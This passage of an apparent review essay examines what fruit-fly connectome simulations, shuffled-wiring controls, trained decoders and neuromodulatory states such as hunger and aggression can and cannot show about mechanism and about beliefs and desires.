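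This is a rather weak test of whether a simulation could replace goal-based prediction. Someone told only that the fly approaches odours and avoids walls could have predicted most of its performance without simulating any neurons. A stronger test would need the network to produce the turn as well, or to approach some odours and ignore others because of its wiring.

### What does beating a shuffled network show?

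Both studies rely heavily on a rewired control. Shiu and colleagues found that sugar activated MN9 in every run of the real network but in only 1 of 100 networks with shuffled connection weights. This is good evidence that the pattern of connections matters. But the comparison somewhat favours the real wiring, because they chose the synaptic strength to make the real network respond to sugar and did not adjust it for the shuffled ones. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) notes that a shuffled version of the fly's compass circuit can hold a heading if each neuron's sensitivity is trained to suit the new wiring, although the activity no longer forms a ring.

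Shuffling a connectome to test whether a detail of its wiring matters can also destroy much more than that detail. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) found that two standard ways of shuffling a simplified fly brain sent more than 10% of the output from its smell neurons straight to descending motor groups, compared with 0.012% in the real connectome. Park's simulated animals evolved to forage, and those with real wiring had no reliable advantage over controls that kept the sensory and motor connections in place and shuffled only the interior.

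Minnick and colleagues used a different model, so Park's result doesn't carry over directly. But in Minnick's model, the rewired mushroom body was almost silent while the smell neurons fired normally, so the rewired fly may have failed because the odour signal never reached the mushroom body. That would show that the broad route between the two matters, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether each neuron's exact partners matter. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) draws a similar distinction using 1,000 rewirings. It reports that the number and strength of each neuron's connections account for the network's gross response, whereas the routing of inputs and some activity patterns in the mushroom body depend on the exact wiring.

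### Turning approach into avoidance

Minnick and colleagues also trained their simulated fly. When something bad happens to a real fly, dopamine triggers a weakening of Kenyon cell synapses, and the fly learns to avoid the odour it was smelling. The simulation included a version of this weakening, but only in the parts of the mushroom body involved in learning about punishment. The experimenters switched on the punishment signal themselves while the simulated fly foraged.

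All 20 flies reached the odour before training, but none did after six training episodes of six seconds each. The valence fell from 1.41 to −0.33, and the flies turned away. This result is more interesting than the navigation because training changed the same synapses that change in real flies, and that change reversed the behaviour.

However, the flies hadn't learned anything about the odour. Punishment alone had almost the same effect, because the Kenyon cells were firing even without an odour. To make learning depend on pairing the odour with punishment, Minnick and colleagues had to reduce the output of one class of excitatory neuron in the smell pathway to 15% of its original strength. The Kenyon cells then mostly stayed quiet without an odour, and flies avoided the odour if they had been punished in its presence but still approached it if they had been punished without it.

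Asis found the same problem in the other connectome, FlyWire, where the excitatory neurons at this stage merged different odours into nearly the same response. Asis reversed the sign of these neurons' output and multiplied the strength of a later connection by eight. After these changes, pairing an odour with punishment cut the approach-promoting output neurons' response to that odour from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes per second, with little effect on their response to an unpunished odour. In flies, the excitatory neurons act partly through electrical synapses, so both models probably went wrong because they treated all of that influence as chemical.

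The avoidance also depended on how Minnick and colleagues read the output. When they used the total activity of the output neurons as the valence, and let punishment affect the whole mushroom body, training weakened the synapses but 19 of 20 simulated flies still went to the odour. A total can't be negative, so it could never make the fly turn away. Good evidence from real flies supports subtracting one group's activity from the other's, but it came from behavioural experiments, not from the connectome.

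### Fitting the unknowns to a task

Another approach is to find the missing values by training a model. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the visual system that detects motion. The connectome fixed which neurons connect to each other, leaving 734 unknown numbers, such as how quickly each type responds and how strong one synapse is between each pair of types. They set these numbers by training the model to estimate motion in film clips, without using any recordings from flies.

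"Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system" describes 50 trained versions of a model wired like the fly's visual system and compares them with 26 earlier studies of real neurons. Taken together, the ten best versions correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types prefers light getting brighter or darker. They also identified the T4 and T5 cells as the ones that respond to motion in particular directions, which biologists already knew.

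A control kept the same wiring but gave the unknown numbers random values, to separate the wiring's contribution from the task's. The model still correctly predicted individual neurons' preferences for bright or dark, but it did poorly on direction. For this circuit, the wiring and the signs of its connections were enough to predict the first property, but predicting direction also required the assumption that the circuit is there to detect motion. That assumption belongs to the top level of Marr's scheme.

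Even the wiring and the task together didn't fully determine how each cell responded. In some of the 50 versions, a T4 cell that should respond to upward motion responded to downward motion, or to no particular direction. These versions did the task only slightly worse than the correct ones. A modeller who had trained only one version could have ended up with a working motion detector that used the wrong mechanism.

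Predictions of this kind also seem to get worse at finer levels of detail. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, the neuroscientist Timothy Currier reports that cell types sharing some of their connections often respond differently to what the fly sees. His colleague Thomas Clandinin thinks connectome-based simulations give a useful sketch of what a brain area does, but that people shouldn't read too much into individual neurons.

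### Finding the walking rhythm

Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, simulated 4,604 neurons that control the front legs. Because the true values were unknown, they gave each neuron a random but plausible sensitivity, threshold, maximum firing rate and speed of response. They repeated the simulation many times with new random values. A result that keeps appearing as these values change is likely to come from the wiring.

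To find the circuit that produces the rhythm of walking, researchers simulated a steady input to 933 excitatory descending neurons, one at a time, and checked whether the leg motor neurons began to fire rhythmically. Only 37 of the descending neurons clearly produced this rhythm. One of them was DNg100, which biologists already knew could make even a headless fly walk.

To find the source of the rhythm, Pugliese and colleagues removed neurons from the simulation one at a time and put back any whose loss stopped it. In 62% of 1,024 attempts, they were left with the same three neurons. DNg100 excites the first, which excites the second. The second excites the third, and the third inhibits the other two. Once those two go quiet, the inhibition fades, and DNg100 starts the cycle again. None of the three has a rhythm of its own, so the rhythm comes from how they are connected.

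Pugliese and colleagues made the clearest new prediction about movement. Nobody had investigated what the DNb08 neurons do, but in the simulation they produced rhythmic activity in the legs. When the team activated these neurons with light in headless flies, the legs moved rhythmically, in a searching or flailing motion rather than a walk. The simulation had predicted the rhythm but not the kind of movement.

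It did not produce a proper walk either. The left and right legs each had a rhythm, but nothing coordinated them, and some muscles probably used in walking stayed inactive. Feedback from the legs may supply part of what is missing. According to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies*, a second team traced connections from neurons that start and stop walking and found a five-neuron circuit that shares one neuron with the three-neuron circuit. The five-neuron circuit sends signals to neurons that inhibit its counterpart on the other side of the body, which could be how the fly alternates its left and right legs.

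## Does a simulation that behaves like a fly explain the fly?

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a neurotechnology company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and starts to eat. According to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. But much of the virtual fly's resemblance to a real fly comes from parts of the simulation that aren't in the connectome.

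### Inside Eon's fly

*How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), Eon Systems' own account, describes a four-step loop. First, an event in the virtual world, such as a foot touching sugar, activates sensory neurons that the team chose. The signal then passes through the brain model that Shiu and colleagues built from FlyWire (Philip Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering). Next, the team converts the activity of a few output neurons into simple commands. DNa01 and DNa02 steer, oDN1 sets the forward speed, another group starts antennal grooming, and the motor neuron MN9 represents feeding. Finally, the body moves, which changes what the fly senses. Brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds.

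FlyWire stops at the neck, so the simulation needs something else to move the legs. Eon used controllers already trained to imitate how flies walk. The brain model sets speed and direction, and the controllers move the legs.

Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. That is reasonable if the aim is prediction. But training had already made the simulated body move like a fly, so it would do so whatever was controlling it.

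Eon Systems is fairly open about the simulation's limits. It feeds visual signals into the brain model but calls them "decorative" because they barely affect what the simulated fly does. The team chose by hand how strongly each stimulus drives the sensory neurons and how much each descending neuron moves the body. The model largely lacks hunger, learning and hormones. The company also warns against treating the simulation as proof that structure alone can recover all of a fly's behaviour. Shiu told The Transmitter that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin. The review *Connectomes* would support calling it a twin only of the fly's wiring, run with assumed dynamics in a single state.

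The taste cues are presumably still there when the fly stops grooming, so the same input could start it walking toward its food again even if nothing in the model has stored a goal. Its return to the food could therefore be mistaken for a lasting desire to eat.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that a simulated fly can walk realistically with a worm's brain. They used the connectome of *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and set the strength of each connection from its synapse count.

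The simulated fly had 148 sensors measuring the angles of its legs and body and how fast those angles were changing. The team fed the readings to the worm's 82 sensory neurons in random combinations. Activity spread through the worm's network to its motor neurons, and a separate artificial network, the decoder, converted that activity into forces at 42 points in the fly's legs. The team trained only the decoder, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to raise a score. The score was higher when the simulated fly's leg movements matched those of real flies more closely.

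The resulting simulated fly walked with realistic joint movements and leg coordination. Worms have no legs, and a fly has more leg motor neurons than a worm has neurons in total, so the worm's wiring can't encode how a fly walks.

The decoder could control the joints because walking is repetitive. As the legs swing, the signals from their sensors rise and fall in a cycle. The worm's network mixes these signals and outputs many different versions of the same cycle, and the decoder learns which combination to send to each joint. Engineers call this arrangement reservoir computing, in which a fixed network, often a random one, mixes the input and a trained readout converts the result into the desired output. Brunton and colleagues say that a random network would have worked equally well, but they didn't run one.

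*eLife* published three reviews alongside the paper. One reviewer asked for a comparison the paper lacked, with a random network, a shuffled worm connectome or some simpler system in place of the worm's, and added that copying a short stretch of behaviour may be easy. Another noted that worms move by rhythmic undulation, so the worm's circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm. These objections weaken the claim that the worm's wiring contributed nothing in particular, but they don't justify inferring mechanism from behaviour, because flies don't use a worm's rhythm to walk.

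Brunton and colleagues knew from the start that their model was absurd. The third reviewer asked whether they could have told from the results if the model was meaningful, had they put a fly's brain in the middle and connected the senses properly.

### Training a controller around the fly's own wiring

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared real wiring with random wiring in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*. Their controller, FlyGM, uses the FlyWire connectome as a fixed set of connections. They trained an encoder for the senses, a decoder for the body and a set of numbers describing each neuron. FlyGM first learned to copy an existing controller and then improved through reinforcement learning. It can walk, turn and fly in simulation.

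They gave three other networks the same training and measured how far each simulated fly's orientation strayed from its target while walking.

| Network | Error walking straight at 2 cm/s | Error in the sharpest turn tested |
|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | 5.0° | 8.3° |
| Rewired connectome | 7.8° | 13.6° |
| Random network | 12.1° | 125.4° |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.8° | 13.9° |

The real wiring did best throughout and learned fastest, so it seems to be a better starting point for training. But the rewired network still kept within 8 degrees of its target on a straight walk. FlyGM also succeeds despite serious errors about the fly. It treats glutamate, a mostly inhibitory transmitter, as excitatory, and its decoder has to replace the missing nerve-cord circuits that move the legs. When Jin and colleagues removed the synapse counts and transmitter signs, the simplified version still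 beat the other networks. Their result is useful for designing controllers, but we learn rather little from it about how flies walk.

When the male connectome came out in September 2026, people on social media posted videos of "fly brains" playing Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber, a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked into how these demonstrations worked. Most of those whose source he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said it was overtrained on one track, failed on others and made little use of what it saw. Mineault considers the connectome "beside the point" in other projects, which trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome itself during training.

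### The cyborg fly

Muñoz Arias (2026) took a more careful approach in *The cyborg fly*. He ran both BANC and the male connectome in simulated bodies, with fixed rules linking motor neurons to joints. When the wiring couldn't produce a behaviour, he added a labelled, engineered substitute that could be switched off.

Without stand-ins, sugar made the proboscis extend in every run with either connectome. Pushing on a leg joint activated motor neurons that resisted the push. Muñoz Arias then replaced the simulated muscles with various motors and artificial muscles, and this reflex persisted in 39 of 40 arrangements. But the wiring never held the body upright. With all six legs on the ground, the simulated fly took uncoordinated steps and tipped over. Stable flight needed a controller that other researchers had trained, although signals from the connectome could steer it.

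He also shuffled the wiring to find out how much detail each result needed. The simulated fly still fed when he moved connections to other cells of the same type, but feeding largely failed when he kept every connection and shuffled the synapse counts. In most tests, the leg reflex also depended on exactly which cells were connected. Some of these comparisons used only five shuffled networks, so the real network would fall outside their range by chance one time in three.

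Muñoz Arias then rebuilt the odour-navigation loop of Minnick and colleagues, whose rewired flies had mostly failed to find the odour. His intact fly reached an average of 22.8 of 32 sources, compared with their 30.25, which missed the standard of accuracy he had set in advance. The rebuilt fly still clearly depended on the handwritten turning rule. With the rule switched off, it reached 1.9 sources, no better than a random walk, even though its network still produced the full valence. In the male connectome, a shuffled network beat the real one by 23.6 sources to 19.7, because his way of scaling the valence left the shuffled network with a large valence.

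When he let the BANC fly's own descending neurons steer instead, it reached 5 sources. It did about as well when he replayed its recorded commands from a different starting direction, so its senses were not guiding it to the food.

### Same wiring, same behaviour, different mechanism

Suppose neuron A excites neurons B and C, and both of these excite a motor neuron M. If one of B and C responds easily and the other is sluggish, the signal reaches M through the responsive one. The wiring and M's firing are the same whichever one that is, so nobody could tell from a connectome or a video of the animal which neuron carries the signal. Researchers could find out by recording from B, or by silencing B and checking whether M stops firing.

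Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one account. It has already occurred in the motion-detecting models of Lappalainen and colleagues, where one type of cell preferred opposite directions of motion in different versions. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* points out that two groups of versions with opposite preferences had almost the same average error on the task, 5.297 and 5.316.

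Recording more neurons narrows the choice. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this with pairs of simulated networks. The "teacher" stood in for a real brain. The "student" had the same connections but not the teacher's values for individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to input. They adjusted the student to match the teacher's activity in a sample of neurons, then checked its predictions for the rest.

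Recording a small sample of neurons was enough to predict the activity of the others well above chance, including in networks based on the larva's movement circuit and the adult's heading circuit. The number of recordings needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on how many neurons there were. If a thousand neurons rise and fall together, we can infer a lot about the others by recording one. Without the connectome, the student's predictions failed.

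This is encouraging for people who want to explain behaviour from wiring, since a connectome and a modest set of recordings may together achieve what neither could alone. A real fly will be harder because the teacher and student were the same kind of network, whereas real neurons may behave in ways that no setting of the student could reproduce.

### A chip with a complete wiring map

Even complete recordings may not be enough to understand a system. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and mapped all 3,510 of its transistors, the tiny switches it computes with. Because engineers know what a transistor does, the map made it possible to simulate the chip perfectly. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey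 Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing one transistor at a time from a simulated chip and checking whether each of three video games still started. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of another 1,565 had no effect. Some of the rest stopped only one game, so a careless researcher might wrongly conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong. Such transistors perform small general operations, such as part of an addition, that one game happens to need when it starts.

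They also looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, much as neuroscientists look for cells that respond to a feature of the world. Several responded strongly, but none had a direct role in setting the brightness. Activity can track a feature without playing a part in how the system handles that feature, and the same problem affects probes of artificial networks.

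Jonas and Kording admit that brains aren't processors and that removing transistors would have been more informative with better-chosen tasks. Their result is still a good reason to be cautious about neurons that seem to represent goals. Silencing the FC2 neurons made flies worse at returning to an odour, but this alone doesn't prove that FC2 activity represents a goal, just as removing transistors doesn't prove that one of them represents Donkey Kong. Showing that FC2 activity is a goal signal also requires evidence about what it tracks and how other neurons use it.

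### What this means for beliefs and desires

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, including Shiu, distinguish a simulation from an emulation in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). A simulation matches a system's outputs, whereas an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes at a chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write just like the diarist, but it will probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out.

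A simulation that merely behaves like a fly can't show that the fly's mechanism makes beliefs and desires redundant. The digital sphinx walks without any fly neurons, but nobody would conclude that real flies walk without theirs. Similarly, a simulated fly that reaches food without a goal signal doesn't show that real flies lack one.

Matching behaviour also cannot establish that a fly, real or simulated, has a belief or a desire. If having a desire requires an inner state with the right role, behaviour doesn't show whether the fly has such a state. Behaviour has more weight on dispositional accounts, but what a creature would do in situations nobody has filmed also matters. For example, a Beat Saber player that fails on a second track can do much less than its video suggests.

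### Controls that would help

The most useful precaution is probably to leave the links between brain and body untrained, or to show that the result holds without training. If a model needs a trained decoder, its makers should test the same decoder design with a random network and a worm's connectome, training it from scratch for each.

Rewired controls also need to be tuned in the same way as the real networks. In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated the leg circuits of two male flies with fixed connection strengths and no learned interface. They tuned three overall settings separately for each network, real or rewired, by searching the same 132 combinations. Many rewired networks were more rhythmic than the real ones, so a leg rhythm is weak evidence that the particular wiring matters.

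The real networks were better than the rewired ones at making opposing muscles take turns. On a scale where 1 is perfect alternation, the two real networks scored about 0.31 and 0.17 in the main test, while their rewired versions scored no higher than 0.15 and 0.08. When Guan and colleagues swapped inputs between the motor neurons of opposing muscles, the alternation disappeared, although the legs kept their rhythm. Swapping inputs among motor neurons that move a joint the same way preserved most of the alternation. These experiments identify a feature of the wiring that produces the behaviour, namely that neurons exciting one muscle tend to inhibit its opponent.

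Equal tuning can still mislead if no fly has the best settings. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* reports that a mushroom-body model with the real wiring remembered odours better than a shuffled version by 9 percentage points when each had its own best settings. When the settings had to agree with imaging of real Kenyon cells, the shuffled version did better by 9 points. But the model with real wiring failed to learn at the setting the imaging suggested, so the reversal points to a fault in the model rather than in the fly's wiring.

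Lesions partly answer the reviewer who asked how anyone could recognise a meaningless model. If a simulation has the fly's mechanism, silencing a group of neurons should affect its behaviour as it would a real fly's. To test a simulation of the return to a lost odour, researchers could silence the simulated FC2 neurons and see whether the fly still walks but gets worse at finding its way back. Eon's fly and the one built by Minnick and colleagues couldn't provide a fair test, because neither relies on FC2 activity to steer.

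## What do hunger and arousal add to the wiring?

Fed flies reject the taste of acetic acid, the main acid in vinegar, but hungry flies accept it as food. It supplies calories but can be toxic. According to the review *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility*, acetic acid activates both the sugar pathway, which promotes feeding, and the bitter pathway, which suppresses it. Hunger strengthens the sugar pathway and weakens the bitter one, which is enough to reverse the fly's response.

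A day or two without food probably changes a fly's connectome very little, so someone who had only the connectome couldn't tell whether the fly will eat. We would naturally add that the fly is hungry, or that it wants food. Whether this means the wiring leaves out desires depends on what hunger and similar states consist of.

### How one circuit can behave in several ways

Transmitters such as acetylcholine usually act on the next cell for a few milliseconds. Neuromodulators mostly work more slowly, by changing the chemistry inside the receiving cell, and their effects can last seconds, minutes or hours. Some make a neuron fire more easily, and some strengthen or weaken its synapses.

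Under the equations of the brain model that Shiu and colleagues built, a neuromodulator could make a neuron fire without changing the number of synapses listed in the connectome. A neuron in the model fires when its voltage rises 7 mV above its resting level. One spike arriving through 100 synapses raises the voltage by about 4.3 mV, so the neuron stays silent. If a neuromodulator doubled the effect of each synapse, the same spike would raise the voltage by about 8.7 mV and the neuron would fire. The neuron would also fire if the neuromodulator left the synapses unchanged but moved the resting voltage 3 mV closer to the threshold.

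Changing all the synapses together has less effect. Shiu and colleagues made every synapse 30% stronger or 30% weaker, and adjusted the sensory input to compensate. The share of correct predictions fell from 91% to 88% with stronger synapses and to 85% with weaker ones. But this is rather weak evidence about the effects of hunger, which alters only some neurons.

Biologists learned how much neuromodulators can do partly by studying crabs. About 27 neurons control the movements of a crab's stomach, and biologists mapped their connections decades ago. The circuit produces a fast rhythm that never stops and a slow one that comes and goes. Some neurons switch between the two rhythms, so the circuit has no fixed division into fast and slow parts. Neuromodulators affect every neuron and synapse in the circuit, and some synapses that are visible under a microscope have no effect until the right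 neuromodulator is present.

A state can also persist as electrical activity. If two neurons excite each other, a brief input may start them firing, and each may then keep the other firing after the input ends. A connectome shows that such a loop exists, but not whether it is active or whether its synapses are strong enough to sustain the firing.

Some neuromodulators spread much further than others. Scheffer and Meinertzhagen give two examples from the fly in *A connectome is not enough*. In the mushroom body, dopamine seems to affect synapses within about 2 micrometres of where a neuron releases it. By contrast, only four neurons are thought to make SIFamide, a small protein involved in sleep and sexual behaviour, but cells all over the brain have receptors for it. There are hundreds of known or suspected neuromodulators, and the effect of two together may not be the sum of their separate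 effects.

### How hunger changes taste

Starved flies respond to weaker sugar and tolerate more bitterness. *Independent, Reciprocal Neuromodulatory Control of Sweet and Bitter Taste Sensitivity during Starvation* (2014) found, by manipulating genes and neurons in the two taste systems, that hunger raises sensitivity to sugar and lowers sensitivity to bitterness independently. Many biologists had believed that hunger changed only sensitivity to sugar, and that the stronger response to sugar masked the bitter taste.

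Inagaki's doctoral thesis, *Neuronal Mechanism of State Control in Drosophila Melanogaster* (2014), describes two chemical pathways through which hunger changes taste. In mild starvation, a pathway from neuropeptide F, a small signalling protein, to dopamine makes the sugar-sensing neurons more sensitive. In severe starvation, a pathway from adipokinetic hormone to short neuropeptide F (a different molecule, despite the name) makes the bitter-sensing neurons less sensitive. Inagaki found no interaction between the two pathways.

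To find where the dopamine acts, Inagaki and his colleagues gave flies an altered dopamine receptor with a gene-switching protein attached. When dopamine binds to the receptor, an enzyme cuts the protein loose. The protein then travels to the cell's nucleus and switches on a visible marker, so the marked cells are those that dopamine has reached. Together with genetic experiments, this showed that hunger causes dopamine release onto the sugar-sensing neurons themselves, which increases the calcium entering them when the fly tastes sugar. Calcium entry is a common measure of a neuron's activity.

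The order of the changes makes sense for the fly. Flies become more sensitive to sugar within about six hours without food, and eating weaker sugar carries little risk. They start to tolerate bitterness only when they are hungrier, and this is more dangerous because many bitter substances are poisonous. People would naturally say that a desperate fly takes bigger risks.

If hunger acts on the bitter-sensing neurons, a starving fly may register less bitterness. "Taking a risk" may not describe this well, because it suggests that the fly registers the bitterness and eats anyway because it wants food so much. In belief-desire terms, hunger would have changed what the fly believes at least as much as what it wants.

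Later evidence complicates this. *Acetic acid activates distinct taste pathways in Drosophila* compared fed flies with flies starved for two days. The bitter-sensing neurons responded equally to lobeline, a bitter chemical, in both groups. The sugar-sensing neurons tended to respond more strongly to sugar in starved flies, but the difference in peak activity was not significant (p = 0.063). The difference in total activity over time was significant at one high sugar concentration. The starved flies were also much more likely to extend the proboscis, so much of hunger's effect probably occurs further into the brain, after the fly has registered the taste. That would be easier to describe as a change in what the fly wants.

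Biologists have also traced part of the path by which sugar in a fly's blood affects its sense of taste. *Hugin-AstA circuitry is a novel central energy sensor* reports that certain neurons in the brain detect high levels of glucose directly. They release a small protein called hugin, which activates a second group of neurons. Those neurons release another small protein that inhibits the taste neurons that respond to sugar, so a well-fed fly tastes sugar less strongly.

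### The neuron that Shiu's model missed

Missing chemistry can make a simulation fail even when its wiring is right. Usnea is one of the cell types that Shiu's model got wrong. Activating it makes real flies extend the proboscis, and silencing it makes them less likely to extend it to sugar, but the model reproduced neither effect.

Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works by releasing a neuropeptide, one of the small proteins that many neurons use as neuromodulators. Cells make neuropeptides as part of longer proteins, which enzymes then cut to size. When the team reduced the activity of *Amontillado*, a gene for one such enzyme, in the Usnea neurons only, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

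This is good evidence that Usnea needs a neuropeptide to function, although it doesn't identify the neuropeptide or show where it acts. In the connectome, Usnea synapses directly onto the neurons that sense sugar and water, so Shiu and colleagues suggest that it may tune their responses. The model also predicted that Usnea would respond to sugar, but in real flies it responds only to water, so neuropeptide release may not fully explain the mismatch.

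The model handles dopamine, serotonin and octopamine badly, as it does neuropeptides. It treats the neurons that release them, about 7% of the total, as ordinary excitatory neurons. A simulated dopamine neuron excites its targets for only a fraction of a second, so it can't leave a sugar-sensing neuron more sensitive for the next hour, which is the effect that matters for hunger.

### Aggression that outlasts its cause

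In *P1 interneurons promote a persistent internal state that enhances inter-male aggression*, Hoopfer, Jung and colleagues (2015) first looked for neurons that make male flies fight. They tested 3,038 strains of fly, each with a different set of neurons that warmth would activate. Nineteen strains became more aggressive, and three of those also courted more, extending one wing as males do when they sing to a female. Almost the only neurons activated in all three strains were a group called P1, which only males have. Activating just 8 to 10 P1 neurons on each side of the brain was enough to produce both behaviours.

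The team then tested whether the effect lasts. They placed two males on either side of an opaque barrier and activated their P1 neurons with flashes of light for one minute. The males sang, although each was alone. The team waited ten minutes before lifting the barrier, by which time the males had stopped singing and had been moving normally for at least five minutes. They still attacked each other more than males whose P1 neurons had not been activated, although the two groups had behaved alike just before the barrier was lifted.

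The barrier rules out the possibility that each attack merely provoked the next. In another test, stimulated males kept attacking a male that didn't fight back. They attacked less if the other fly lacked the chemicals that normally coat a male's body, so a male's behaviour depends on what he meets as well as on his aroused state.

The males' behaviour also depended on the strength of the stimulation. At up to 20 flashes per second, they fought more but rarely sang. At 30 or more, they sang and fought less while the light was on, then went back to fighting once it was off. *The neural basis for a persistent internal state in Drosophila females* reports a similar pattern for a related group of neurons called pC1. The highest levels of activation made females more receptive to mating, whereas somewhat lower levels, after a delay, made them more aggressive. A small set of neurons may therefore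 influence several behaviours, and their level of activity may help determine which one occurs.

These experiments used artificial stimulation, and Hoopfer and colleagues couldn't show that males need P1 neurons to fight under ordinary conditions. P1 neurons also don't stay active after the light goes off, so something else must maintain the state. In *Neurons that Function within an Integrator to Promote a Persistent Behavioral State*, Jung, Kennedy and colleagues (2020) found a likely candidate in pCd neurons, which P1 neurons activate indirectly. The pCd neurons do stay active, and without them P1 stimulation no longer has lasting effects on courtship and aggression. Activating pCd neurons alone does little, but it prolongs and strengthens a response that a female's cues have already started.

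Jung and colleagues also produced the state without stimulating P1, by letting males briefly meet a female. The males were more aggressive afterwards, and interrupting the activity of their pCd neurons abolished this effect. This makes it much more likely that the state affects the behaviour of ordinary flies.

It is less clear what to call this state. Hoopfer and colleagues speculate that it could act as a memory of a mating partner, which would give a male a reason to drive off rivals. Such a memory would resemble a belief that a female is nearby. The state could equally be a raised desire to mate, or a general social arousal that is neither belief nor desire. One way to find out would be to move the male to a new place after he has met the female. If he has registered where she is, he should be more aggressive there than elsewhere, whereas arousal would persist after the move.

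### A loop that looked right on the map

In female flies, the connectome led to a testable explanation for lasting aggression. Two types of neuron that promote fighting, aIPg and pC1d, excite each other through many synapses, and the aIPg neurons also excite one another. These connections could keep the neurons active after a stimulus ends.

In *Cell type-specific contributions to a persistent aggressive internal state in female Drosophila*, Chiu, Robie and colleagues (2025) kept pairs of females apart with a sliding door while they stimulated one type of neuron for 30 seconds. When they opened the door ten minutes later, females whose aIPg neurons they had stimulated fought more than controls. In preliminary tests, the effect was gone by 30 minutes. Stimulating pC1d had no lasting effect unless they also stimulated a third type, pC1e, which doesn't cause aggression on its own.

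Silencing pC1d did not end the aggression early, which suggests that the loop between aIPg and pC1d was not maintaining it. The females could interact throughout and may have kept each other fighting, which weakens this test a little. But recordings of the neurons support the same conclusion. After stimulation, activity in both types decayed with a time constant of 5 to 20 seconds, the time it takes to fall by about two thirds, so almost none would have been left after two minutes, let alone ten.

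Chiu and colleagues conclude that other neurons must maintain the state, perhaps with the help of neuropeptides. The aIPg neurons seem to produce a neuropeptide called short neuropeptide F, which is also involved in the starving fly's tolerance of bitterness. In an earlier study, some other neurons stayed active after pC1d and pC1e were stimulated together for minutes, so a different loop may still be responsible. The connectome was useful because it suggested a specific explanation that an experiment could rule out.

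### What the worm adds

The worm *C. elegans* is a good check on this, since biologists have had decades to test its wiring diagram. They learned early that the number of synapses is a poor guide to importance. The neurons that sense a touch on the worm's tail make 31 synapses with 11 kinds of neuron. When biologists killed cells with a laser, they found that only one of those kinds is essential for the worm to speed away. The touch neurons connect to it through two chemical synapses and two electrical ones.

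The same wiring can even serve opposite behaviours. A sensory neuron called ADL responds to a chemical that other worms give off. Its chemical synapses make the worm avoid the source, while its electrical synapses help make worms gather. A receptor for neuropeptides can shut down the gathering circuit and leave the avoidance circuit working.

Researchers can now measure how signals spread by activating one neuron with light and recording how others respond. The Simons Foundation (2022) calls this measuring "causal connectivity". *Structure, function and dynamics of the C. elegans nervous system*, a conference abstract, reports such measurements for more than 10,000 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. Shiu and colleagues cite recent worm recordings of this kind as evidence that anatomy alone doesn't predict the spread of activity well, partly because neurons also signal to each other outside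 synapses.

Anatomy still predicts a good deal. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* cites evidence that highly connected hub neurons are closely associated with patterns of activity across the worm's brain, and that inhibiting several hubs disrupts those patterns. The worm's wiring is therefore informative, but it is only one of several things a modeller needs.

Some signals that pass between neurons without a synapse can be mapped too. Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016), in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used gene expression data to find pairs of neurons where one makes a neuromodulator and the other makes its receptor, so a signal could pass between them. For dopamine, serotonin and similar chemicals, they found a network in which a few cells broadcast to many. These are possible connections, since the genes don't show when a cell releases a neuromodulator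 or how far the chemical travels. Diao, Elliott and colleagues (2017), in *Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network*, did similar mapping for the neurons that control how a developing fly sheds its old cuticle. They also worked out what many of the target neurons do, which brings their map closer to an explanation.

### Are desires what the connectome leaves out?

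Inagaki writes that behaviour "cannot be predicted from a 'connectome'", because a chemical map lies on top of the synaptic one. That seems right, but the chemical map also describes a mechanism. The amount of dopamine reaching a sugar-sensing neuron is as physical as the number of synapses on it. To imitate hunger in Shiu's simulation, a modeller could make the sugar-sensing neurons fire faster for the same drop of sugar and weaken the bitter pathway, without mentioning what the fly wants. Someone who thinks neuroscience will make desires redundant can therefore accept every experiment on hunger and arousal and ask for a bigger model.

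The connectome also omits many things that nobody would call desires, such as the electrical synapses behind the escape jump. It omits the strengths of the synapses that store what a fly has learned, which have more to do with beliefs. But it includes many of the neurons through which hunger and arousal work. The limits of electron microscopy determine what the map shows and what it omits, and there is no reason to expect that division to match the one between mechanism and desire.

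None of this counts against flies having desires either. If a desire is an inner state with a certain role, a chemical could well be part of that state. But higher sensitivity to sugar does too little to fill that role, because it only makes one response to one kind of stimulus easier.

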